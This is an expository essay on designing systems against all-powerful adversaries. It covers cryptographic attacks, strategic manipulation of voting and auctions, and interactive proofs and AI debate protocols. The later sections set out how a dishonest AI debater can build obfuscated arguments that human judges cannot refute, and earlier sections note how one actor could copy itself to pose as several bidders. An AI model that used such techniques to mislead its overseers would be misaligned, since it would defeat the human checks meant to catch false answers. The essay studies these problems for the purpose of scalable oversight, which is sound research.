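The two RSA factoring records of September 2026 came from better engineering, with a known method run on faster hardware. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reported that factoring an 829-bit challenge number took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the second record took about 30 years of graphics-processor time, spread over as many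 as 2,048 processors for ten days.

These records show why RSA keys have to be so long. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, because factoring methods are far better than guessing. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the September record, which a large computing company could manage. The 2,048-bit keys now in common use would take about 35 billion times as much. That figure assumes that the attacker uses today's method, so it is a poor guide to what an adversary with a better method could do. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two further advances against 1,024-bit keys, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

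A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so organisations are moving to replacements, many of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of these ciphers depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding short routes between points. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make the ciphers more efficient.

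On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than expected. As *n* goes from 256 to 1,024, the exponential function 2^*n* grows from 2^256 to 2^1024, while the quasi-polynomial function *n*^(log₂ *n*) grows only from 2^64 to 2^100.

The actual attack has far larger exponents than this example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size, while the new algorithm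 has its advantage when the components themselves grow. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

Other parts of the same work supported the security of lattice ciphers. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. It also proved results that strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considered all this meaningful evidence for ciphers built on unstructured lattices. It also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each, which is a sensible request after the false start on AES.

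Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. That seems reasonable, since the algorithm exploits the patterns that make these lattices efficient, and the panel expects someone to improve the algorithm soon. CIRG mentions that OpenAI refuted a more basic assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that recent attacks on structured lattices use the refutation. The hypothesis was that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

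Some findings remain secret. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but did not say which systems were affected, an omission Soghoian (2026) complains about in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reports a similar assurance from the two companies. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows their system, and they should probably also assume that the enemy knows an attack they haven't heard of.

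### Planning for a bound that fails

A designer who assumes that an adversary has limited computing power should therefore plan for that assumption to fail. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which one cipher can quickly replace another. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes this as changing algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. These measures suit any rule that relies on participants lacking computing power, such as a voting rule that is safe only because it is hard to calculate which false vote would help the voter.

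However, replacing a broken cipher protects only messages sent afterward, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them after a breakthrough. Messages sent with a properly used one-time pad don't carry this risk. When secrets must last for decades, this is the best reason to accept the extra burden of security against unlimited computing power.

### What the proof leaves out

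Even the one-time pad protects only against the adversary its designers assumed, who listens and calculates. Suppose the enemy can also alter messages. The general sends 01, the encrypted order to retreat, and the enemy changes the first digit to make it 11. The commander applies the key, reads 00, and holds the position, so the enemy has changed the order without knowing what it was. If designers anticipate this attack, they can add a short tag computed with more secret key, which makes a successful forgery as unlikely as they wish, even for an adversary with unlimited computing power.

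Other attacks bypass the mathematics. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Leaks like this, through the physical behaviour of equipment, are called side channels. Attackers can also exploit programming mistakes. Before it found the flaw in HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. Those errors could expose data even when the cipher itself was sound. An adversary can also telephone the clerk who keeps the pads, pretend to be from headquarters, and ask for a copy, which a highly persuasive actor may find easier than breaking any cipher.

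Ciphers with the stronger guarantee can fail because they are difficult to use. Kerckhoffs also required that a cipher be easy to use, and one-time pads are not. In the early 1940s the Soviet Union needed so many pads that their makers duplicated thousands of pages. American codebreakers in the Venona project noticed the repeated keys and, with limited computing power, eventually read all or part of about 3,000 secret messages.

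## Voting and auction rules designed for perfect strategists

The second-price auction is safe against a bidder who can predict every rival, because honest bidding is best whatever the rivals do. Elections with three or more candidates have no equally good rule, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Since then, computer scientists have tried to protect elections the way cryptographers protect messages, by making the calculation needed to cheat too long to finish.

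### Why an honest vote is not always the best one

In a Borda count with three candidates, each voter ranks them all, and a candidate gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and none for each last. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two voters prefer B, then A, then C.

| Ballots of the two B supporters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (honest) | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
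| B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

The two B supporters take two points from A and elect their favourite by pretending to prefer C to A. If only one of them did this, A and B would tie at 7.

A's supporters can do the same to B. If all five voters put their favourite's main rival last, A wins with 6 points and C comes second with 5, even though everyone likes C least. In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia describe an imaginary election with 209 voters in which the supporters of the two leading candidates put the rival leader last, and a third candidate wins despite being the one 202 of the voters like least. So the best ballot depends on what the other voters do, and a voter who can predict them has an advantage.

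The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extends this beyond the Borda count to any rule that takes a ranking from each voter and picks a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking, and at least three candidates can win, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

Strategy-proof rules become possible if any one of the conditions is dropped. With two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof, since voting for the one you like less can only help that candidate. If the rule can use chance, officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but a candidate with 1% support would have a 1% chance of winning. On some questions, people are also likely to have only certain kinds of preferences. Suppose three people want tax rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, each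 prefers rates closer to their own, and they agree to adopt the middle proposal. The person who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 90%, because 20% would still be the middle proposal, and asking for less than 20% would only lower the result.

The theorem shows that some voter in an ordinary election would sometimes gain by lying. It does not show how often this happens or how hard it is to find the right lie.

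### Making the lie hard to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed to protect elections by making manipulation hard to compute. They imagined a manipulator who already knows every other ballot, and asked how much computation it takes to find a ballot that elects a chosen candidate. Like the adversary in Kerckhoffs's principle, this manipulator has almost all the information, so the protection has to come from the difficulty of the calculation. If the calculation took millions of years, a useful lie could exist without anyone finding it.

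For most familiar rules, however, the calculation is easy. The manipulator puts the favoured candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate whose total would stay below the favourite's. In the example above, suppose one B supporter has already voted B, C, A and the other is still deciding. The four ballots already cast give A 6 points, B 5 and C 1. Putting B first brings B to 7. Putting A second would bring A to 7 as well, so the voter puts C second and A last, and B wins 7 to 6. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under the Borda count, plurality voting and several other rules.

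They also found that the method fails against a rule chess federations use to break ties. Each candidate scores a point for every rival whom a majority ranks lower. If candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Putting a favourite first can therefore have the side effect of raising a competitor's score, so the manipulator can no longer fill in the ballot one place at a time and may have to consider complete rankings. Thirty candidates have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible rankings, and a machine that checked 10^18 of them a second would need over eight million years.

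Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding the right ballot under this rule is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and a quick method for one such problem would yield a quick method for all. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices.

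### Why most elections are easier than the worst case

A problem is NP-complete because of its hardest cases, and the cases that come up in practice may be easy. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The problem is NP-complete, but a computer solves it quickly if the numbers are small. A cipher with this weakness would be useless, since its users need almost every key to be hard to find.

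Real elections also tend to have few candidates. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a manipulator who knows the other ballots can try every ranking if the winner is easy to compute.

In 2003 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that adding a preliminary round could make an election hard to manipulate, but in 2006 they argued that reasonable rules are usually easy to manipulate. They assumed that moving a candidate up the ballots doesn't hurt that candidate, and that the manipulators can swing the result between exactly two candidates. The manipulators then only have to put whichever of the two they prefer first. The second assumption usually held in their simulations, but Faliszewski and Procaccia note that the simulations covered only particular patterns of votes and small numbers of candidates.

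In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved a more general result for three candidates and voters with random preferences. If a rule treats all candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship, a voter who replaces an honest ballot with a random one has a non-negligible chance of gaining. With three candidates a voter has only five false ballots to try, so the result mainly concerns how often a chance to cheat comes up.

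Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to larger numbers of candidates in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009). They found that reordering just four neighbouring candidates on a ballot helps the voter often enough to matter. A ballot with 30 candidates has 27 such groups of neighbours, and each group has 24 possible orders. A manipulator can therefore test every change of this kind in fewer than 650 steps, instead of searching 10^32 rankings.

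Real voters don't rank candidates at random, so these proofs leave room for doubt about actual elections. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) tested the single transferable vote on both random votes and votes from real elections. This rule seems to be one of the harder ones to manipulate, yet in almost every election, a computer easily found a false ballot that would help a single voter or proved that none existed. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that this is true of any such election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

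Faliszewski and Procaccia concluded that all the research so far suggested no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that the question was still open. Designers have little reason to wait for the answer, because a rule that is hard to manipulate by hand gives an advantage to whoever has the best software. Faliszewski and Procaccia observe that software agents have the patience and computing power to manipulate such a rule, and no moral duty to vote honestly.

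Large electorates are protected in a different way, because one vote rarely matters. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein found that, under rules like the Borda count, a group of manipulators almost always succeeds if it is much larger than the square root of the number of other voters, and almost always fails if it is much smaller. With a million other voters, the threshold is around a thousand manipulators. A lone genius can therefore do very little in such an election, but an actor who controls many thousands of votes can usually win with a simple strategy.

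### Bidders who act together

Participants who coordinate can also defeat strategy-proof rules, especially when an auction sells several items at once. The standard strategy-proof rule for selling several items is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which generalises the second-price auction. Bidders state what each item or combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value everyone else receives.

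Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. A large company values the pair at 10 and has no use for just one. Two small companies want one licence each and value it at 3. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins, because 10 is more than the small companies' combined 6. It pays 6, which is what the licences would have been worth to the small companies if they had won them instead.

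Now suppose each small company bids 10. Their bids add up to 20, so they win. If the first small company had stayed away, the others could have received at most 10, either by giving both licences to the large company or by giving one to the second small company. With the first company present, the second still receives a licence for which it bid 10. The others have lost nothing, so the first company pays nothing. The second pays nothing for the same reason. The government earns nothing, and licences worth 10 to the large company go to the two small ones, which value them at 6.

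The auction is still strategy-proof, because neither small company gains by lying on its own. If one bids 10 and the other honestly bids 3, both still win, but the first pays 7 for a licence worth 3 while the honest one pays nothing. Each company depends on the other to exaggerate, and rivals may not trust each other that much.

One person using two names doesn't have this problem. Suppose a single bidder values each licence at 3. The bidder would lose to the large company with an honest bid of 6 for the pair, but could win both licences for free by registering as two bidders and bidding 10 under each name. Strategy-proofness concerns what a participant reports, and it depends on the auctioneer knowing how many participants there are. The auctioneer therefore has to check identities, which is harder if an actor can copy itself or set up many convincing companies.

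The auctioneer may cheat too. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6, the auctioneer can charge the winner 9.50 by claiming that was the second bid. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) study auctioneers who break the rules whenever no single bidder could notice. In their model, the bidders' private values are independent and only winners pay. They prove that the only strategy-proof auction in which the auctioneer has no reason to cheat is the ascending one, where the price rises until one bidder remains.

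### A borrowed majority

Users of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, governed it by voting, with voting power based on the tokens they had deposited. An emergency provision allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal after only a day. This looked safe on the assumption that no participant could raise the enormous sum needed to acquire two-thirds of the votes.

In April 2022 an attacker took a cryptocurrency project's funds by borrowing, for a few seconds, enough money to control its vote. The attacker used "flash loans", which are taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The lender needs no collateral because the software cancels the whole transaction if the repayment fails. The attacker first submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to themselves. A day later, in one transaction, they borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it to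 gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. The project lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

The project's own software allowed every step. A designer who had imagined a voter with unlimited money, even one of ordinary cleverness, would have found the flaw. A simple rule would have made a flash loan useless, either counting only tokens deposited before the proposal appeared or making voters keep their tokens deposited for a day after the vote.

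### Rules that reward good strategists

A designer who thinks only about brilliant participants can make the opposite mistake. Until 2005, Boston filled each public school's places with the pupils who had ranked it first, in order of priority, then gave any remaining places to those who had ranked it second, and so on.

Suppose three schools have one place each. Ana, Ben and Carl all like Northfield best, Eastwood second and Southgate least. Ben has the highest priority at Northfield and Ana at Eastwood, while Carl has the lowest priority everywhere. If all three rank the schools honestly, Ben gets Northfield, Ana gets Eastwood and Carl gets Southgate. But if Carl's parents rank Eastwood first, it admits him immediately. Ana loses Northfield to Ben, finds Eastwood full, and ends up at Southgate.

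Ana's parents could have prevented this by ranking Eastwood first. If all the parents were perfect strategists who knew the priorities, Ana would get Eastwood and Carl would get Southgate, just as if everyone had been honest. In this example, a test that used only perfect strategists would not reveal the harm, which comes from the difference in skill between Carl's parents and Ana's. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites a 2008 article by Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez for the point that rules like Boston's may harm parents who do not strategise well.

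Boston replaced its rule with deferred acceptance, under which schools hold places for pupils only provisionally. Pupils rejected by one school apply to the next on their list, which may drop someone with lower priority to make room. If Carl ranks Eastwood first, the school holds a place for him until Ana applies, and then gives it to her. Every pupil's best strategy is to rank schools honestly. Zhu and colleagues explain that a rejection under the new rule does not hurt a pupil's chances at the next school, and that this was a key argument for the change.

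### Making the safe choice obvious

A strategy-proof rule protects people from their own mistakes only if they understand that honesty is safe. Li describes a bidder in a second-price auction who values an item at $10 and considers bidding $11. An $11 bid might win the item for well under $10, and a $10 bid might lose, so the higher bid can look better. To see why it isn't, the bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time.

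Li calls a rule *obviously* strategy-proof if, whenever participants could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending auction meets this condition. For a bidder who values the item at $10, quitting while the price is below $10 gains nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at $10 cannot lose them money. Once the price is above $10, staying cannot gain them anything, so they may as well quit. Li proved that the strategies that meet this condition are exactly the ones that a person who cannot reason case by case could recognise as best.

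To test the idea, Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University in 2015 and put them in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of an ascending auction. Each prize was worth a shared random amount between $10 and $110 plus a private random amount of up to $20 to each bidder, and bidders knew only their own totals. The groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version with a random surcharge of up to $3, to check whether the ascending auction had an advantage only because people had seen one before. The table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played perfectly.

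| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, considering that the winner of an ordinary auction would make only about $4 if everyone played perfectly.

Li found the same pattern in a much simpler task, in which four people divided four cash prizes in order of priority. In one version they submitted rankings, and each person received the highest prize on their list that was still available. In the other they took turns choosing. Ranking only required putting sums of money in order, but 29% of the lists contained mistakes. The result differed from perfect play in 36% of games with rankings and 7% of games with turns. In a single-round version with 404 people and prizes of up to $15, the figures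 were 40% and 8%.

The auction results don't test Li's explanation on its own, because bidders in the ascending auction could also see how many rivals were still in. The way the rule is described may matter too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people bid more truthfully in a sealed auction when the instructions describe it as a rising clock, even though this description doesn't make the rule obviously strategy-proof. If so, some organisations could get part of the benefit by rewriting their instructions.

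Some problems have no obviously strategy-proof rule. Li proved that top trading cycles, a standard method of exchanging goods such as houses, has no obviously strategy-proof version when three or more people take part. In sales of several items, requiring such a rule can also reduce the expected value achieved, but when the items are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof rule achieves at least half of the best possible expected value. Li considers the requirement too strict when the bidders are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the auction.

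### Language models as participants

Recent experiments suggest that a language model can play expertly under one rule and poorly under another. Shah and colleagues compared five models with human results that they reconstructed from published experiments. The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model from 2025, and GPT-4o is an older model without extended reasoning.

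| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.7% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

In the common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most, so bidders need to allow for this in their bids. GPT-5-mini was almost perfect in the private-value auctions but made substantial errors here. It also failed to complete any ascending auctions, the format that helps people most. When the researchers asked whether it would stay in at each price, it stated its whole strategy at once instead of deciding price by price, so they had no bids to record.

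Older models can also make mistakes when honesty is the best strategy. Zhu and colleagues gave four of them a school-choice task under deferred acceptance. The prompt listed each pupil's true preferences, so the models only had to copy them, but they ranked between 1% and 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding a short explanation that rejections only redirect an application reduced the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

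In auctions, some of these models seemed to bid the same way regardless of the rules. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value for the item on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, although bidding below value makes sense only in the first case. Explaining the rules helped less with newer models, which already bid close to their values. An automated judge found that 45% of the newer models' written plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans. The bidders couldn't communicate with one another or register under a second name, so the experiments don't test those forms of cheating, which strategy-proofness doesn't cover.

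Designers may still find weaker models useful as stand-ins for people. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the three large models without extended reasoning had difficulty with roughly the same auctions as people did. But their mistakes differed in size and often in direction, since people tend to bid too much in second-price auctions and most of the models bid too little. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to predict which of two rules people will find harder, but not how badly people will play. GPT-5-mini made too few mistakes in the private-value auctions to be useful for this comparison.

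## Proof systems in which a weak checker questions an unlimited expert

Nobody else can check the preferences that voters and bidders report, but a checker has some chance of catching a lie about mathematics, because a mathematical claim is true or false whatever the person making it wants. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, studied how much a checker can learn from an expert who has unlimited computing power but may be lying. In their method, called an interactive proof, the expert is the prover and the checker is the verifier. The verifier can toss coins and ask questions, but has only polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim being checked.

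An interactive proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also prevent any prover, however much computing power it has, from convincing the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. This second condition protects against an unbounded adversary, as the one-time pad does.

### Catching a liar with a coin

Suppose a verifier has two maps, each showing 30 towns and the roads between them, with no names or distances. The prover claims that the road networks are different, meaning that no pairing of the towns on one map with those on the other makes all the roads match. If the networks were the same, the prover could show it by giving the right pairing, which the verifier could check road by road. It is less obvious how to show that they differ, because there are far too many pairings to rule out one at a time.

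The verifier can use this test:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two maps.
2. Redraw the chosen map with the towns in random positions.
3. Show the prover the new drawing and ask which map it came from.
4. Compare the answer with the coin.

If the networks differ, the drawing matches only one of the maps, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are the same, the drawing is equally likely to have come from either map, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. A prover that falsely claims the networks differ therefore has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

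The prover never explains how it recognises the maps. The verifier ends up almost certain of the answer without following any of the reasoning behind it.

### How far questioning reaches

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then Adi Shamir, worked out which questions a verifier can settle in this way. The result, written IP = PSPACE, is that the yes-or-no questions with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A computer could answer by going through every possible game, storing only one at a time, but on a large board this would take far longer than the age of the universe. By questioning a prover, a verifier can check the answer in polynomial time,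 so a weak checker can verify far more than it could apparently compute by itself.

The sum-check protocol, a central technique in these proofs, reduces checking one enormous sum to a series of small checks. Suppose the question is how many of the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 make "*x* or *y*" true. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* is 1 when that is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of its four values. That sum is 3, but a lying prover claims it is 4.

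The verifier asks for the sum of *x* + *y* − *xy* over *y* only, leaving *x* as an unknown. The correct reply is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2 when *x* is 0 and 1, a total of 3. A prover claiming a total of 4 has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1. The verifier then picks a random number up to a million, say 7, and substitutes it for *x*. The prover's formula gives 15 and the correct one gives 8, so the prover has to defend another false sum. It sends a formula for *y*, the verifier picks a second random number, and the verifier can then calculate *x* + *y* − *xy* directly and compare the result with the prover's formula. The verifier misses the lie only if one of the random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the verifier picks two numbers, so the chance is at most about two in a million.

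A verifier could easily add up four values without help. With 100 unknowns there would be about 10^30 values, but the protocol would need only 100 rounds. Longer statements produce curves that can cross more than once, so the verifier chooses from a larger range of numbers.

### Paying for the truth

In *Rational Proofs* (2012), Azar and Micali assume that the expert still has unlimited computing power but now wants only to earn as much as possible on average. The verifier offers a payment that is highest when the expert tells the truth, and never checks the answer.

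For the question above, the prover gives only a number. The verifier sets *x* and *y* at random and checks whether "*x* or *y*" is true. Let *p* be the prover's answer divided by 4, and let *s* be *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The verifier pays 1 + 2*p* − *s* dollars if the statement is true and 1 + 2(1 − *p*) − *s* if it is false. This adapts a rule for paying weather forecasters and other experts on uncertain events.

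| Prover's answer | Average payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $1.125 |
| 2 | $1.50 |
| 3 (correct) | $1.625 |
| 4 | $1.50 |

The verifier can set these payments without knowing the answer, but it must know how many cases there are and how to test one at random. The chance that a random case succeeds must also depend on the answer. Finally, the verifier has to be right about the prover's motives, since the prover will say 4 if somebody offers it 20 cents to do so.

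The incentive to answer correctly can be extremely weak. On average, a wrong answer costs the prover, in dollars, twice the square of the error, measured as a share of all cases. With 100 unknowns, a prover whose count is off by one loses about 10^−60 dollars. Even an error of 7% of all cases costs about a cent, so a prover who has to pay for electricity would do better to estimate. Azar and Micali's proof avoids this problem by assuming that calculation is free and that the prover will pursue the highest average payment, however small the difference.

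If the verifier asks several questions, the prover might lie early on to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by making each later payment so much smaller that it can never compensate for an earlier lie. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a verifier who pays the prover can settle harder questions in a fixed number of rounds than one who uses ordinary interactive proofs. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the two methods settle exactly the same questions. Payment can therefore reduce the number of rounds needed, but the verifier has to trust that the prover wants to earn as much as possible.

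### Two experts before a judge

Sum-check depends on knowing exactly how the calculation works. The verifier put 7 in place of a true-or-false value, which makes sense in a formula. If one step is instead a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair, that person can answer yes or no, but nobody can say what the judgement would be "at 7". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them.

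Adding a second expert avoids this problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with each rewarded only for winning. In one of their examples, which involves counting primes, suppose one system, Alice, says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must then state how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and the other system, Bob, chooses which half to dispute next.

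| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes below 2^100 would take about 100 rounds.

A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers come with easily checked evidence. A second adviser can attack that evidence and the first can reply, and each further exchange appears to let the judge settle harder questions. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can use debate to settle every question in PSPACE, the same set as with interactive proofs. This result still holds when the calculation consults human judgement as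 a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a calculation by a circuit with about a million components, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits of the debate.

These results assume optimal play, in which each side always makes the best possible move. Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's lie, and for the primes below 2^100, finding out would take an enormous calculation. Irving and his colleagues hoped that in real debates it would be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. In their small experiment, two programs argued about handwritten digits by revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

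### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people argued physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with the kind of public number that RSA encryption uses. A quick test shows that such a number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits her argument into two steps, saying that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one step is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice can split that range again. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't give it away by accident.

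The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, because some honest arguments look the same. An honest debater may present a thousand correct steps while a dishonest opponent insists that one must be wrong. In a dishonest argument, 999 of the thousand steps may be correct, so a judge who checks one at random will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell the arguments apart in the RSA example, because testing for primes is much easier than factoring, but they found no such clue in their physics debates.

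They also give a recipe for these arguments that takes ordinary cunning rather than superhuman intelligence. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has built up many false assumptions from which to argue.

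Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking random steps would expose a flawed one, either because the argument isn't too long or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were. But an expert may be right for reasons that meet neither condition. For example, years of experience can justify 90% confidence in an answer even if the expert has no argument that an outsider could check step by step.

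### Making refutation affordable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper calls this doubly efficient debate because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

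The protocol also allows for judges who disagree with one another. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she expects three-quarters of human raters to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, the raters judge that study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters agree with her. This is efficient only when small changes in people's judgements have little effect on the final answer. Even then, the "constant" number of judgements required can be large. In the most favourable case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, their formula gives roughly 20 million judgements to settle one challenge. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, and a practical version would need far fewer.

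The more serious limitation is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in a form people can check. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and it leaves open what happens when the judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

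*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again splits arguments into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. She earns more the further off Bob is, but loses if she names the wrong direction. A human judges the last round.

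Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one, it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same again, his next error is likely to be about one point, so she can't profit from a flaw she can't find. If Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim, he must eventually contradict himself or the human judge. The stakes rise with each round, so Alice then wins more than the total she has lost.

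The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she know the answer to every smaller claim in her argument and that the argument be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. In a proof with ten essential steps, the same 1% can create a 10% chance of error, and dividing each step into ten more increases that chance. Alice may therefore lose with a correct proof. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, so the protocol fails to reward some true answers in order to avoid rewarding false ones.

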